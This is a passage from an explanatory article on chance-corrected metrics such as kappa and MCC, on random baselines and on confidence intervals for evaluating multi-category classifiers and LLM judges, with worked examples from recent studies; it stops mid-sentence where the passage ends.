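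When categories have a natural order, evaluators often use quadratic weights, which reduce credit in proportion to the square of the distance between the two categories. On a five-point scale, a rating that is one point off earns 94% of the credit, and a rating two points off earns 75%. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* uses quadratic weights to compare two evaluators' ratings of clinical risk in chatbot answers about wisdom-tooth surgery. Most sets of 50 categories have no such order, and few evaluators would want to set a separate credit for each of the 1,225 pairs of categories.

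A hierarchy reduces the number of choices needed to set the weights. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) describes an older method from Juan Mezzich and colleagues that divides the number of labels two raters have in common by the number of different labels they used. If every answer consists of a group and a category, two answers that share only the group have one label in common out of three, so the mistake gets a third of the credit. The group-only classifier then scores 0.44. The weights still depend on the structure of the hierarchy. With another level above the groups, the same mistake would get half the credit, because two labels out of four would match.

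Moons and Vandervieren's measure weights each category by importance and can include subcategories that a rater can choose only after choosing the main category. For example, psychiatrists might first choose a broad disorder and then a specific form of it. Moons and Vandervieren write that the weights depend "entirely on the research context". They designed the measure for human raters. When each rater picks a single category, it becomes Fleiss' kappa, so for a classifier it has the same drawback as Scott's π.

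### Who decides what a mistake costs

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, proposes weighting errors by how serious they are. The evaluator sets a penalty for each kind of error, preferably with help from experts in the task, and averages the penalties over the test items. The evaluator then divides this average by the average penalty for always giving the best single answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score above 1 is worse than ignoring the input. Speech researchers already use this approach to evaluate systems that recognise speakers or languages.

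In the customer-message example, the classifier files 12% of all messages under "other" although they are complaints, gives 4% the wrong complaint label and mistakes 2% for complaints. If every error has a weight of 1, its weighted error is 0.18, against 0.20 for always answering "other", a reduction of 10%. If a message mistaken for a complaint still has a weight of 1, but a mislabelled complaint has a weight of 2 and an overlooked complaint a weight of 5, the classifier's weighted error is 0.70, against 1.00 for always answering "other", a reduction of 30%.

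Only the company that receives the messages can say which costs are realistic. Benchmark authors rarely know who will use a classifier or for what, which is a good reason to publish the confusion matrix so that users can apply their own costs. Measures without explicit weights still imply a choice of costs. Ferrer shows that accuracy treats all errors as equally costly, and that balanced accuracy makes the cost of an error inversely proportional to the frequency of the true category.

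Ferrer's method also allows answers that are not categories. For example, a medical system might recommend more tests instead of deciding whether a patient has a tumour. Similarly, the group-only classifier could be allowed to name a group, which would reflect what it can distinguish more accurately than a guess at one of the group's five members.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a popular alternative to κ. With two categories, it is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels, written as ones and zeros. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to judge predictions of protein structure. For Finley's tornado forecasts it is 0.38, slightly above κ and well below J.

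In 2004 Jan Gorodkin extended it to K categories for work on the structure of RNA, where some predictions were too unreliable to count as either yes or no and needed a third category. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, go through the derivation, which averages the covariance between true and predicted labels over all categories. Opitz gives a compact form of the result:

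MCC = (A − p_e) / √((1 − P)(1 − Q))

Here p_e is the expected agreement from κ, P is the sum of the squared prevalences and Q is the sum of the squared prediction shares.

MCC has the same numerator as κ. Delgado and Tibau prove that the two measures are equal when the confusion matrix is symmetric, and the formula shows that they are equal whenever the classifier uses each label as often as that category occurs. Otherwise MCC is further from zero, unless both are zero. Grandini and colleagues write that κ tends to be slightly higher than MCC, but their own four-category table gives κ = 0.838 and MCC = 0.841.

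They also count it as an advantage that MCC includes every entry of the confusion matrix. With more than two categories, this is true only in a weak sense, because the formula uses only the accuracy and the row and column totals. MCC therefore doesn't measure whether errors stay within a group. The group-only classifier has an MCC of 0.184, the same as its κ.

Some software and papers use other extensions. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) considers "macro" and "micro" versions, which start from a separate yes-or-no table for each category. The micro version adds those tables together before calculating the correlation. The result is exactly S, so a classifier that always gives the same answer can score well on it.

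### The dispute over MCC

Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have been the most prominent advocates of MCC. In 2020 they argued in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that researchers should prefer it to accuracy and F1 for two-category problems. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extended the argument to J and markedness in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They point out that MCC is high only if the classifier finds most positive and most negative items and if most of its positive and negative answers are right. J can be high even when most of the positive answers, or most of the negative ones, are wrong.

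However, MCC depends on prevalence. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an MCC of 0.80 when half the items are positive and 0.26 when 1% are. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this as an obstacle to comparing results across datasets. Chicco and colleagues concede this and say it might be best to ignore MCC if the mix of categories in a test set is arbitrary, as it often is in medical studies.

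Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, adds that answer keys contain mistakes and shows in simulations that these can raise or lower MCC. In one case, a classifier no better than a coin toss gets a fairly high MCC. This can happen only if the answer key shares the classifier's mistakes, because the two would be uncorrelated if their errors were unrelated. The problem is serious for anyone who uses one language model to write the answer key for another, but κ and J are just as vulnerable to it.

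Many papers repeat that MCC is "generally regarded as a balanced measure", a claim that *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traces to anonymous edits on Wikipedia.

Delgado and Tibau conclude that κ is unfit for comparing classifiers because a worse classifier can get a higher κ in some unbalanced settings. But if "worse" simply means that a right answer on the same test set has been changed to a wrong one, κ can rise only if it was already negative, however many categories there are.

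Once there are three categories, MCC can rise when a classifier makes more errors. Suppose 100 photographs show 80 dogs, 10 cats and 10 foxes, and a classifier labels every cat and fox correctly but labels 70 of the dogs as cats. Its MCC is 0.38 and its κ is 0.16. If it also labels the remaining ten dogs as cats, κ falls to 0.11 but MCC rises to 0.40.

The cause is the term Q, which favours classifiers that use their labels unevenly, as Opitz notes. This is sometimes reasonable. On a balanced test with 50 categories, a classifier might name the same category for 92% of the items but be right whenever it names any other. Its accuracy would be 10% and its κ 0.082, like the even-error classifier's, but its MCC would be 0.21. It would also convey more information, 0.45 bits against 0.12, because its less common answers are always right.

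Some evaluations report both κ and MCC. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, which tested whether a language model could judge the quality of medical trials, added MCC because κ can mislead when categories are uneven. Close agreement between the two provides little reassurance because they share a numerator. A gap between them shows only that the model used its labels at different rates from the answer key, and the row and column totals show this more directly.

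## Baselines, sampling error and repeated attempts

Every chance-corrected score depends on a hypothetical guesser. The formulas so far have defined that guesser, but an evaluator can instead choose a stronger or weaker baseline, which must be scored by the same rules as the classifier. Because real tests contain a limited number of items, a guesser sometimes scores well by luck. This happens more often when someone reports only the best of several attempts.

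### What the guesser knows

In the constant classifier's test set, one of the 50 categories holds 40% of the items. A guesser's accuracy on it depends on what the guesser knows:

| Guesser | What it knows | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks every category equally often | The list of categories | 2% |
| Guesses in proportion to the prevalences | How common each category is | 16.7% |
| Always names the commonest category | Which category is commonest | 40% |
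| Simple model | Surface features of each item | Depends on the items |

If a guesser ignores the items, their expected accuracy is an average of the prevalences, weighted by how often they name each category. This average can't exceed the largest prevalence, so always naming the most common category gives the highest expected accuracy possible without looking at the items. Guessing in proportion to the prevalences is a weak baseline. On this test set, a classifier with 30% accuracy would easily beat it but would have lower accuracy than a guesser who always names the most common category.

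The most common category should be identified from training data or an earlier sample, not from the test itself. Suppose 100 test items are drawn at random from 50 equally common categories. One category will usually have five or six items by chance, so guessing that category every time, after seeing the test labels, would give 5% or 6% accuracy instead of the expected 2%.

Label shuffling randomly reassigns a classifier's answers to the test items, which simulates a guesser that gives each answer as often as the classifier does. The average accuracy over many shuffles approximates kappa's p_e, and the spread shows how much accuracy varies by chance. A classifier that only guessed would score higher than all of 99 shuffles about 1% of the time. Researchers who train a classifier often shuffle the labels before training and retrain after each shuffle, which takes much longer. For a language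 model that is already trained, shuffling the answers is enough.

### The best blind guess for each measure

The strongest baseline under one measure can be weak under another. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives the best random-guessing baseline for each of many two-category measures. The baseline labels a share θ of the items, picked at random, as positive and the rest as negative, using the θ with the highest expected score. For accuracy, this means always predicting the more common category. For κ and J, every θ has an expected score of 0.

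For F1, the best blind strategy is always to answer "positive", which scores 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of the items is positive. On a heart-disease dataset where 46% of the patients were ill, this strategy scores 0.629. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on that dataset, and two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored lower, which a reader could not tell from their F1 scores without knowing the baseline.

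*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no other guesser that ignores the input does better on average, as long as the measure doesn't depend on the order of the items. It leaves the case of more than two categories open, but the answer is easy to work out for macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores. The best strategy that ignores the input is to guess each category in proportion to its prevalence, which gives 1/K for K categories. On the constant classifier's test set that is 2%, while always naming the most common category gets 1.1%.

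### Opponents that look at the items

A classifier can beat every blind guesser by using a shortcut. In *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) trained five small language models to tell Quebec French from the French of France. On new texts from the same kinds of sources, all five had a macro F1 above 95%. They then gave the models sentences that came in pairs, identical except for a regional word or expression and the grammar around it. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Chaoui and Khoury suggest that the training may have rewarded cues such as topic and style. A simple model trained only on topic words could have shown how much of the 95% such cues explain.

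*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) compared language models with a random chooser. The models had to hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing one of a few fixed descriptions, such as "about the size of a football". Seven models and three scoring rules gave 21 results. The choice reliably depended on the objects in all 21, but in eight of them Huynh could not distinguish the model's position on the main scale from that of the random chooser. A baseline that used only the literal similarity of words also did better than most of the models. Evidence that a model responds to its input is therefore not enough to show that it does the intended task.

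### How scoring rules set the chance level

Chaoui and Khoury also asked eight large language models which sentence in each pair was the Quebec French one. They asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences. Random guessing is right 50% of the time in one order, but only 25% of the time in both orders. Always picking the first sentence is also right 50% of the time in one order, but never in both.

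Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse were right in both orders for only 7% to 12% of the pairs, well below the 25% expected by chance. They picked the first sentence 82% to 92% of the time. Their below-chance scores revealed this strong bias, which a test with a single order would have hidden.

The chance level also affects comparisons between systems. The trained models rate each sentence separately, so the order of the sentences can't affect them and guessing gives 50%. The best of them, CamemBERT, ranked 72.5% of the pairs correctly. GPT-5.4 was right in both orders for 66.6% of the pairs, where guessing gives 25%. After correction for chance, GPT-5.4 scores higher than CamemBERT, with 0.55 compared to 0.45.

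However, the 25% chance level applies to a guesser who picks afresh each time. A guesser who always chose the longer sentence would give the same answer in both orders and be right on about half the pairs, if length is unrelated to region. With 50% as the chance level, GPT-5.4 scores only 0.33. Chaoui and Khoury caution that their chance levels don't make the two kinds of test equivalent.

With 50 equally common categories, a guesser that picks a category at random on each of two attempts is right both times on 0.04% of items, on average. A guesser that always gives the same answer is right both times on 2% of items. A system that is right both times on 2% of items therefore scores fifty times higher than the first guesser but the same as the second.

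Other rules raise the chance level instead of lowering it:

| An item counts as right if … | Uniform guessing, 50 categories | Best blind strategy, constant classifier's test set |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 2% | 40% |
| The right label is among the top five | 10% | 44.9% |
| Any of five separate attempts is right | 9.6% | 44.9% |
| Both of two attempts are right | 0.04% | 40% |

Uniform guessing among K categories gives a top-k score of k/K, but always guessing the k most common categories can score much higher. With 50 categories whose frequencies are distributed like those of words, a fixed list of the ten most common includes the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 20% for uniform guessing. If results are averaged over categories instead of items, every fixed list of k categories scores k/K.

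Pass@k counts an item as right if any of k attempts succeeds. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a statistical model whose pass@k estimates from five trials per task stay close to a reference based on 80 trials. Blind guessing almost never works for tasks like writing a program, so the chance level hardly matters there. But with a fixed list of 50 categories, a uniform guesser is right at least once in 80 attempts on 80% of the items.

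### Invalid and open-ended answers

A guesser always gives a valid answer, but language models sometimes don't. Chaoui and Khoury let the models answer that two sentences were equivalent and counted this as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer 37% of the time, a strong and correct preference 32% of the time, and a strong and wrong preference 30% of the time. When it gave a strong preference, it was right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Its overall score of 32% looks far worse than chance because the "equivalent" answers counted as wrong.

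Counting invalid answers as wrong is reasonable if users need an answer every time. The right random-guessing baseline then depends on the question. Someone who picks at random from Chaoui and Khoury's five equally likely response options, two for each sentence and one for "equivalent", is right 40% of the time in one order and 16% of the time in both. Leaving invalid answers out is riskier, because a model could raise its score by answering only easy items. With 50 categories, replacing invalid answers with random guesses would add at most two percentage points compared with counting them as wrong, so it matters more whether a report counts them as wrong or leaves them out.

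Open-ended questions have no fixed number of categories, so 1/K is undefined. The chance level is often close to zero if an answer must match exactly, but a score that rewards partial similarity can have a higher one. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, asked language models to decipher encrypted texts. On texts encrypted with AES, a modern standard that the models had no realistic way to break, six models had no exact matches. Their answers still scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, based on how many characters must be changed to get the right text.

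Shuffling can estimate the chance level in such cases. The evaluator compares each answer with the correct text for a different item, and the average similarity shows how alike any two texts of that kind are. The same method works for questions like those of Desai and colleagues, who asked models to name a text's author without giving them a list to choose from.

### How often a guesser gets lucky

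An expected accuracy is only an average. If a guesser is right with probability p on each of n independent items, the exact binomial test gives the probability of at least x right answers:

P(x or more right) = the sum over i from x to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. With 50 categories and 100 items, a uniform guesser gets two right on average, but gets five or more right with a probability of 0.051. An accuracy of "2.5 times chance" on such a test may therefore be luck. Ten or more right answers, five times chance, have a probability of only 0.00003. If the test has just 20 items, five times chance means two right answers, and a guesser manages that 6% of the time.

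Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, brought this problem to the attention of researchers who decode brain signals, often from small samples. They generated 100 sets of random noise, divided each arbitrarily into two or four categories, and trained three kinds of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% for two categories and 50% for four, although there was nothing to learn. Real brain recordings from before the start of a task gave similar results.

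They also published a table of the accuracy needed for significance at the 5% level. The last column below extends it to 50 categories.

| Items | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories | 50 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% (1.4) | 40% (1.6) | 25% (2.0) | 10% (5.0) |
| 100 | 58% (1.2) | 32% (1.3) | 18% (1.4) | 5% (2.5) |
| 500 | 53.6% (1.1) | 28.2% (1.1) | 15% (1.2) | 3% (1.5) |

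*Chance ratio in brackets.*

The same amount of luck produces a much larger ratio when there are many categories. A classifier has to exceed the values that Combrisson and Jerbi describe as minimums, not just match them. With two categories, for example, a guesser gets 14 or more out of 20 right with a probability of 0.058, which misses the 5% level. This matters most with many categories, because one more right answer changes the result a lot. For 50 categories and 100 items, five right answers narrowly miss the 5% level, while six have a probability of 0.015.

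Later brain-decoding studies have used the method. *From pronounced to imagined*, which tries to identify imagined words, uses a threshold of 24.5% instead of 20% for five categories and 200 samples. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* applied the method to recordings outside the original sample and found that its classifiers did not beat chance on those recordings.

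The formula assumes that the items are independent and that the classifier is fixed before the test. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, breaks this assumption because the training sets overlap. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* advises against binomial tests with cross-validation and suggests shuffling labels instead. In Combrisson and Jerbi's simulations, the two methods gave similar thresholds, though shuffling was slightly stricter.

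*Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* retrained its six-category classifier on shuffled labels and used a t-test to compare the real accuracies with those from the shuffled labels. If every shuffle counts as a separate observation, running more shuffles can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Counting how many shuffles match or beat the real score avoids this problem.

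The usefulness of a binomial test also depends on its baseline. The constant classifier's 40% accuracy is highly significant when compared with uniform guessing. In the less extreme example of the customer messages from the section on kappa, the classifier had 82% accuracy, against 80% for always answering "other". Its answers match the true labels of the 250 messages far more often than shuffled answers would, so κ is clearly above zero. But there are just ten messages that the classifier gets right and the constant answer gets wrong, and five where the reverse is true. A split at least that favourable to the classifier happens 15% of the time by luck, so the test doesn't establish that the classifier is more accurate than the constant answer.

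### The best of many guessers

If 20 systems guess on the test with 50 categories and 100 items, the probability that at least one gets five or more right is 1 − 0.949²⁰, or about 65%. The same happens when a developer tries 20 prompts on one model and reports the best result.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. If F is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than x items right, then

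P(the best of t guessers gets x or more right) = 1 − Fᵗ

From these probabilities they also calculate the average score of the best guesser. For two categories, 100 items and ten attempts, it is 57.5%, or 1.15 times chance. With 50 categories, ten attempts are enough to more than double the chance level:

| Attempts | Average accuracy of the best guesser | Chance ratio | Right answers needed for significance at 5% |
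|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 2.2 | 7 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 200 | 6.7% | 3.4 | 9 |

*For 50 categories and 100 items.*

Ten right answers, or five times chance, would be convincing even as the best of 200 attempts.

Yauney and Mimno tested six fairly small language models on 16 tasks, each with at most 200 items. They varied the worked examples in the prompt and kept the best result from up to 200 versions. Of 288 best results, 255 were above the ordinary chance level, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the best random guesser. This was much less common in published experiments with stronger results or larger tests. In two sets of experiments that tried ten prompts per task, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results above ordinary chance did not beat the best random guesser.

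When used to predict success on new items, the stricter baseline gave fewer false alarms than the ordinary one, but its predictions were right slightly less often overall (79% against 82%). It helps avoid false claims, but it will sometimes reject a prompt that works.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Similar prompts often succeed and fail on the same items, so the best of 20 prompts tends to gain less from luck than the best of 20 independent guessers, and the correction is then too strict. Testing the chosen prompt once on fresh items avoids the problem. Otherwise, readers need to know how many attempts there were. Yauney and Mimno examined 20 conference papers from 2023 and found three that explicitly reported the best result from several prompts. Only one of the three included the number of times the test items had been used.

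Researchers can also select a best result without trying several prompts, by picking out the categories with the highest recall. Suppose a table lists the recall for each of 50 categories, with 20 items per category. A system that guesses uniformly at random will, on average, reach a recall of 10% or more in three categories, and readers could easily mistake these for categories that the system has begun to recognise.

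### Intervals for accuracy, the ratio and kappa

A significance test checks whether guessing could explain a result, while a confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with it. The textbook formula for the interval, accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are few right answers. If a system gets none of 20 items right, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true accuracy is certain. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items, gives the same interval because every new sample also contains no right answers.

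The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed accuracy A on n items, its limits are

[A + z²/(2n) ± z√(A(1 − A)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With none of 20 right, it runs from 0% to 16%, so a true accuracy of eight times chance with 50 categories is still possible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the textbook formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100.

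On a balanced test set, putting the limits for accuracy into the formulas for r and κ gives the limits for those scores. For a system with 10% accuracy on 50 categories:

| Items | Accuracy | r | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 2.2 to 10.7 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 2.8 to 8.7 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 4.1 to 6.0 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

"Five times chance" on 100 items is thus anything from about three to nine times chance.

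When the categories are uneven, the conversion doesn't work for κ, because p_e also varies from sample to sample. For 1,000 of the customer messages, treating p_e as known gives an interval for κ of about 0.27 to 0.44, while letting accuracy and label frequencies vary together gives 0.30 to 0.42. With this many items, the bootstrap is a convenient way to get the second interval, provided it recalculates p_e for every resample.

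None of these intervals allows for errors in the answer key. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, an LLM judge that had "substantial" agreement with people produced a difference that looked highly significant but was false. Scoring more items with the same judge would have made the false result look more certain.

### Related items and new items

Many test sets contain items that resemble each other, such as several questions about one text. Suppose 100 items consist of 20 sets of five near-copies, and a guesser picks at random from 50 categories but gives the same answer to every copy in a set. One lucky guess then produces five right answers, so the probability of five or more right answers is 33%, compared with 5% if the guesser answered each item independently.

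The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters of related items instead of single items. Chaoui and Khoury built their 1,205 sentence pairs by placing each of 241 pairs of regional expressions in five contexts, so they resampled the 241 expression pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in both orders for 93.5% of the sentence pairs, with an interval of 90.5% to 96.3%. Treating the sentence pairs as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, about 92.1% to 94.9%. The 1,205 sentence pairs gave about as precise an estimate as 276 independent ones would have.

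The effect was larger in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models reason in games. Cluster bootstrap intervals for four models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so this is equivalent to losing about 94% of the data.

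The right width for an interval also depends on which kind of accuracy it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

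Running a model many times on the same questions can determine its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. Some uncertainty always remains about its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on questions of that kind in general, because other questions might have been harder or easier. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

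Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. They recommend statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These statistical models often give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions about the data.

When a test has dozens of categories, they may themselves be a sample from a larger set. Results from a brain-decoding test with 50 words apply to other words only with added uncertainty, because a different choice of words could have given a different score. Resampling words along with the recordings is one way to account for this. Thousands of extra recordings of the same 50 words would not remove that uncertainty.

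### Tiny but certain, large but doubtful

With enough items, almost any difference from chance becomes statistically significant. If a classifier is right on 2.5% of 100,000 independent items in 50 equally common categories, its accuracy is more than 11 standard errors above the 2% expected from uniform guessing. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, but κ is only 0.005.

Having many categories makes this combination more likely. On a balanced test set, the number of standard errors by which a classifier exceeds chance is approximately

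z = κ × √(n(K − 1))

A κ of 0.02 reaches z = 2 with about 10,000 items when there are two categories, but with only about 200 when there are 50, although the approximation is rough for so few items. The difference arises because a uniform guesser's accuracy varies much less around 2% than around 50%. With dozens of categories, a very low κ can therefore be statistically significant even on a test of ordinary size.

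*The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* notes that an accuracy barely above chance can be enough for neuroscientists, who often want to show that brain signals contain some information about what a person sees or does. The same classifier would be useless to someone who needs correct labels.

A classifier with real ability can also get a result that isn't significant. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) shows that testing a classifier's accuracy can be less likely to detect a difference between populations than statistical tests designed for that purpose. When there are many categories, one reason is that accuracy ignores near misses. On a test of five items, the group-only classifier would name one category correctly on average, and a uniform guesser gets at least one right about 10% of the time. But the group-only classifier would find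 the right group all five times, which a guesser does about once in 100,000 tests.

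## Chance correction in current AI evaluations

AI researchers now use kappa mostly to check whether a language model's labels agree with people's. Reports on systems that choose among dozens of categories more often give plain accuracy alongside a chance level.

### Results with 14 to 94 categories

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies AI agents that learn when to consult a stronger model. It uses a language model to label each failed run with its main cause of failure, chosen from 14 categories. People checked 40 of these labels and agreed with 87.5% of them. The table compares this result with three from earlier sections.

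| System | Categories | Accuracy | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Duan, words from brain recordings | 50 | 12.3% | 6.2 | 0.105 |
| Parikh, language models from five answers | 94 | 28.1% | 26 | 0.273 |
| *Ask Your Advisor*, causes of failure | 14 | 87.5% | 12 | 0.865 |
| Parikh, language models from forty answers | 94 | 92.5% | 87 | 0.924 |

With this many categories, S stays within two percentage points of accuracy. The chance ratio ranks Parikh's five-answer method above the failure labels, even though the method is wrong 72% of the time and the labels are wrong 12.5% of the time.

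None of this shows what κ would be if some categories were much more common than others. If one cause accounted for half of the failed runs and the other 13 shared the rest evenly, chance agreement would be about 27% and κ about 0.83. At 87.5% agreement, even a mix this uneven would change κ only slightly.

### One choice among 14, or 14 yes-or-no questions

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed the 14 labels from 150 recorded runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The labels cover flaws in a system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check the result. Agreement between the human annotators was κ = 0.88.

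Cemri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 model as an annotator. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives its accuracy as 94%, with κ = 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* cites both numbers as a reference point for its own judge's 87.5%. The two percentages measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the judge is worse than o1. In Cemri and colleagues' scheme, a run can have several failures at once, so the annotator answers a separate yes-or-no question for each of the 14 failure types.

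Most of the right answers to those questions are "no", and the exact share can be calculated from the published scores. The o1 model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83.3% of its "yes" answers were right. If people answered "yes" to a share p of the questions, o1 missed failures on 0.23p of the questions and raised false alarms on another 0.154p. These errors must add up to the 6% of questions that o1 got wrong, so p is about 16%, or roughly two failures per run. An annotator that always answered "no" would therefore be about 84% accurate. Chance agreement between o1 and people is 74%, which reproduces the published κ of 0.77.

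To compare the two judges, we can score *Ask Your Advisor*'s labels as yes-or-no questions too. Each wrong label then counts as two errors among 14 answers, so accuracy rises from 87.5% to 98.2%, well above o1's 94%. If we pool all the yes-or-no answers, κ is 0.865, exactly the S of the original 14-way choice. On this scale, *Ask Your Advisor*'s judge scores 0.87 and o1 scores 0.77, even though o1's accuracy looked higher at first.

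The lead isn't secure because, with only 40 runs, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 74% to 95%, which puts S between 0.72 and 0.94. Naming the main cause of a failure may also be easier than finding every cause.

Other researchers reuse the list with different judges. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept the original instructions but replaced o1 with gpt-5-mini. It found that training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0%. The κ of 0.77 does not measure how well gpt-5-mini does this job. In SWE-Misbehavior, three judges that answered the same question about the same runs had κ values ranging from 0.85 to about zero.

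### What people do with ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages to ChatGPT by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). One of them explains in *chatgpt really does offer mundane* that the classifying model was given up to ten earlier messages for context, and calls the task "an art rather than a science". A later comparison of four countries, also titled *How people use ChatGPT*, reuses the scheme and reports that it has 24 categories.

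The researchers checked the classification against human labels for 149 conversations from a public collection. The labelers agreed with each other on topics with κ = 0.46, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study.

Two people guessing uniformly among 24 categories would agree about 4% of the time, but three broad topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) make up nearly 80% of conversations. At the level of these topics, two people who chose labels at random but at realistic rates would agree at least 21% of the time. With chance agreement at 21%, a κ of 0.46 corresponds to about 58% raw agreement, which is 14 times the level expected from uniform guessing but less than three times the level expected from guessing at realistic rates.

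Low agreement between people also limits how well any classifier can score against them. In the know-or-guess model, each person knows the right topic for a share a of the conversations and guesses the rest. Two such people agree with κ = a², and a flawless classifier agrees with either of them with κ = a. If κ between two people is 0.46, a flawless classifier would therefore get about 0.68. This is a rough guide because some conversations have no single right topic, but a κ of 0.6 between this classifier and a person would be a good result.

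Agreement between people on the quality of the interaction was κ = 0.13. The review calls this agreement "practically non-existent", which may be too harsh. The low κ could be another case of the prevalence paradox, and the raw agreement would show whether it is.

### Five categories, two of them nearly empty

Many databases of drug research don't record what kind of experiment produced each result. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to fill in this information from the text descriptions. The experiments fall into only five categories of extremely uneven size. Of 1,097 experiments, 784 used cells, 252 were biochemical, 53 used whole organisms, six used tissue and two were "cell-free".

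The article gives accuracy along with the recall and precision for each category. From these we can work out balanced accuracy and, approximately, κ.

| Model | Accuracy | κ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.9% | 0.95 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 0.92 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7% | 0.90 | 67% |
| Always "cell-based" | 71.5% | 0 | 20% |

Chance agreement is about 56%, but the models are so accurate that κ is still at least 0.90. Balanced accuracy gives a different result, because the eight experiments in the two rarest categories carry 40% of its weight. Gemini's ten-point lead on this measure comes from a single experiment, one of the two cell-free ones, which no other model recognised. Gemini used the cell-free label about a dozen times, nearly always wrongly.

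Even the answer key is doubtful for these eight experiments. For seven of them, a second database that van Weesep and colleagues consider more trustworthy has a different label. The two databases differ on 24 of the 236 experiments they both cover, about 10%. The models differed from the answer key on only 2% to 5% of their test set, though that is not the same set of experiments. Balanced accuracy would be badly misleading as the main score here.

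### Twenty-one judges and a gap of 39 points

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent study of κ for LLM judges. It covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. In each benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 in which one answer is objectively right, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

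Norman and colleagues compare κ with exact match, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. On MT-Bench, κ was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than exact match for every judge, and 38.6 points lower on average. They call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

Their explanation is that MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie) in roughly equal numbers, so that chance agreement is about one third. They say that an exact match of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a κ near 0.48. It doesn't. With 85% agreement and p_e = 1/3,

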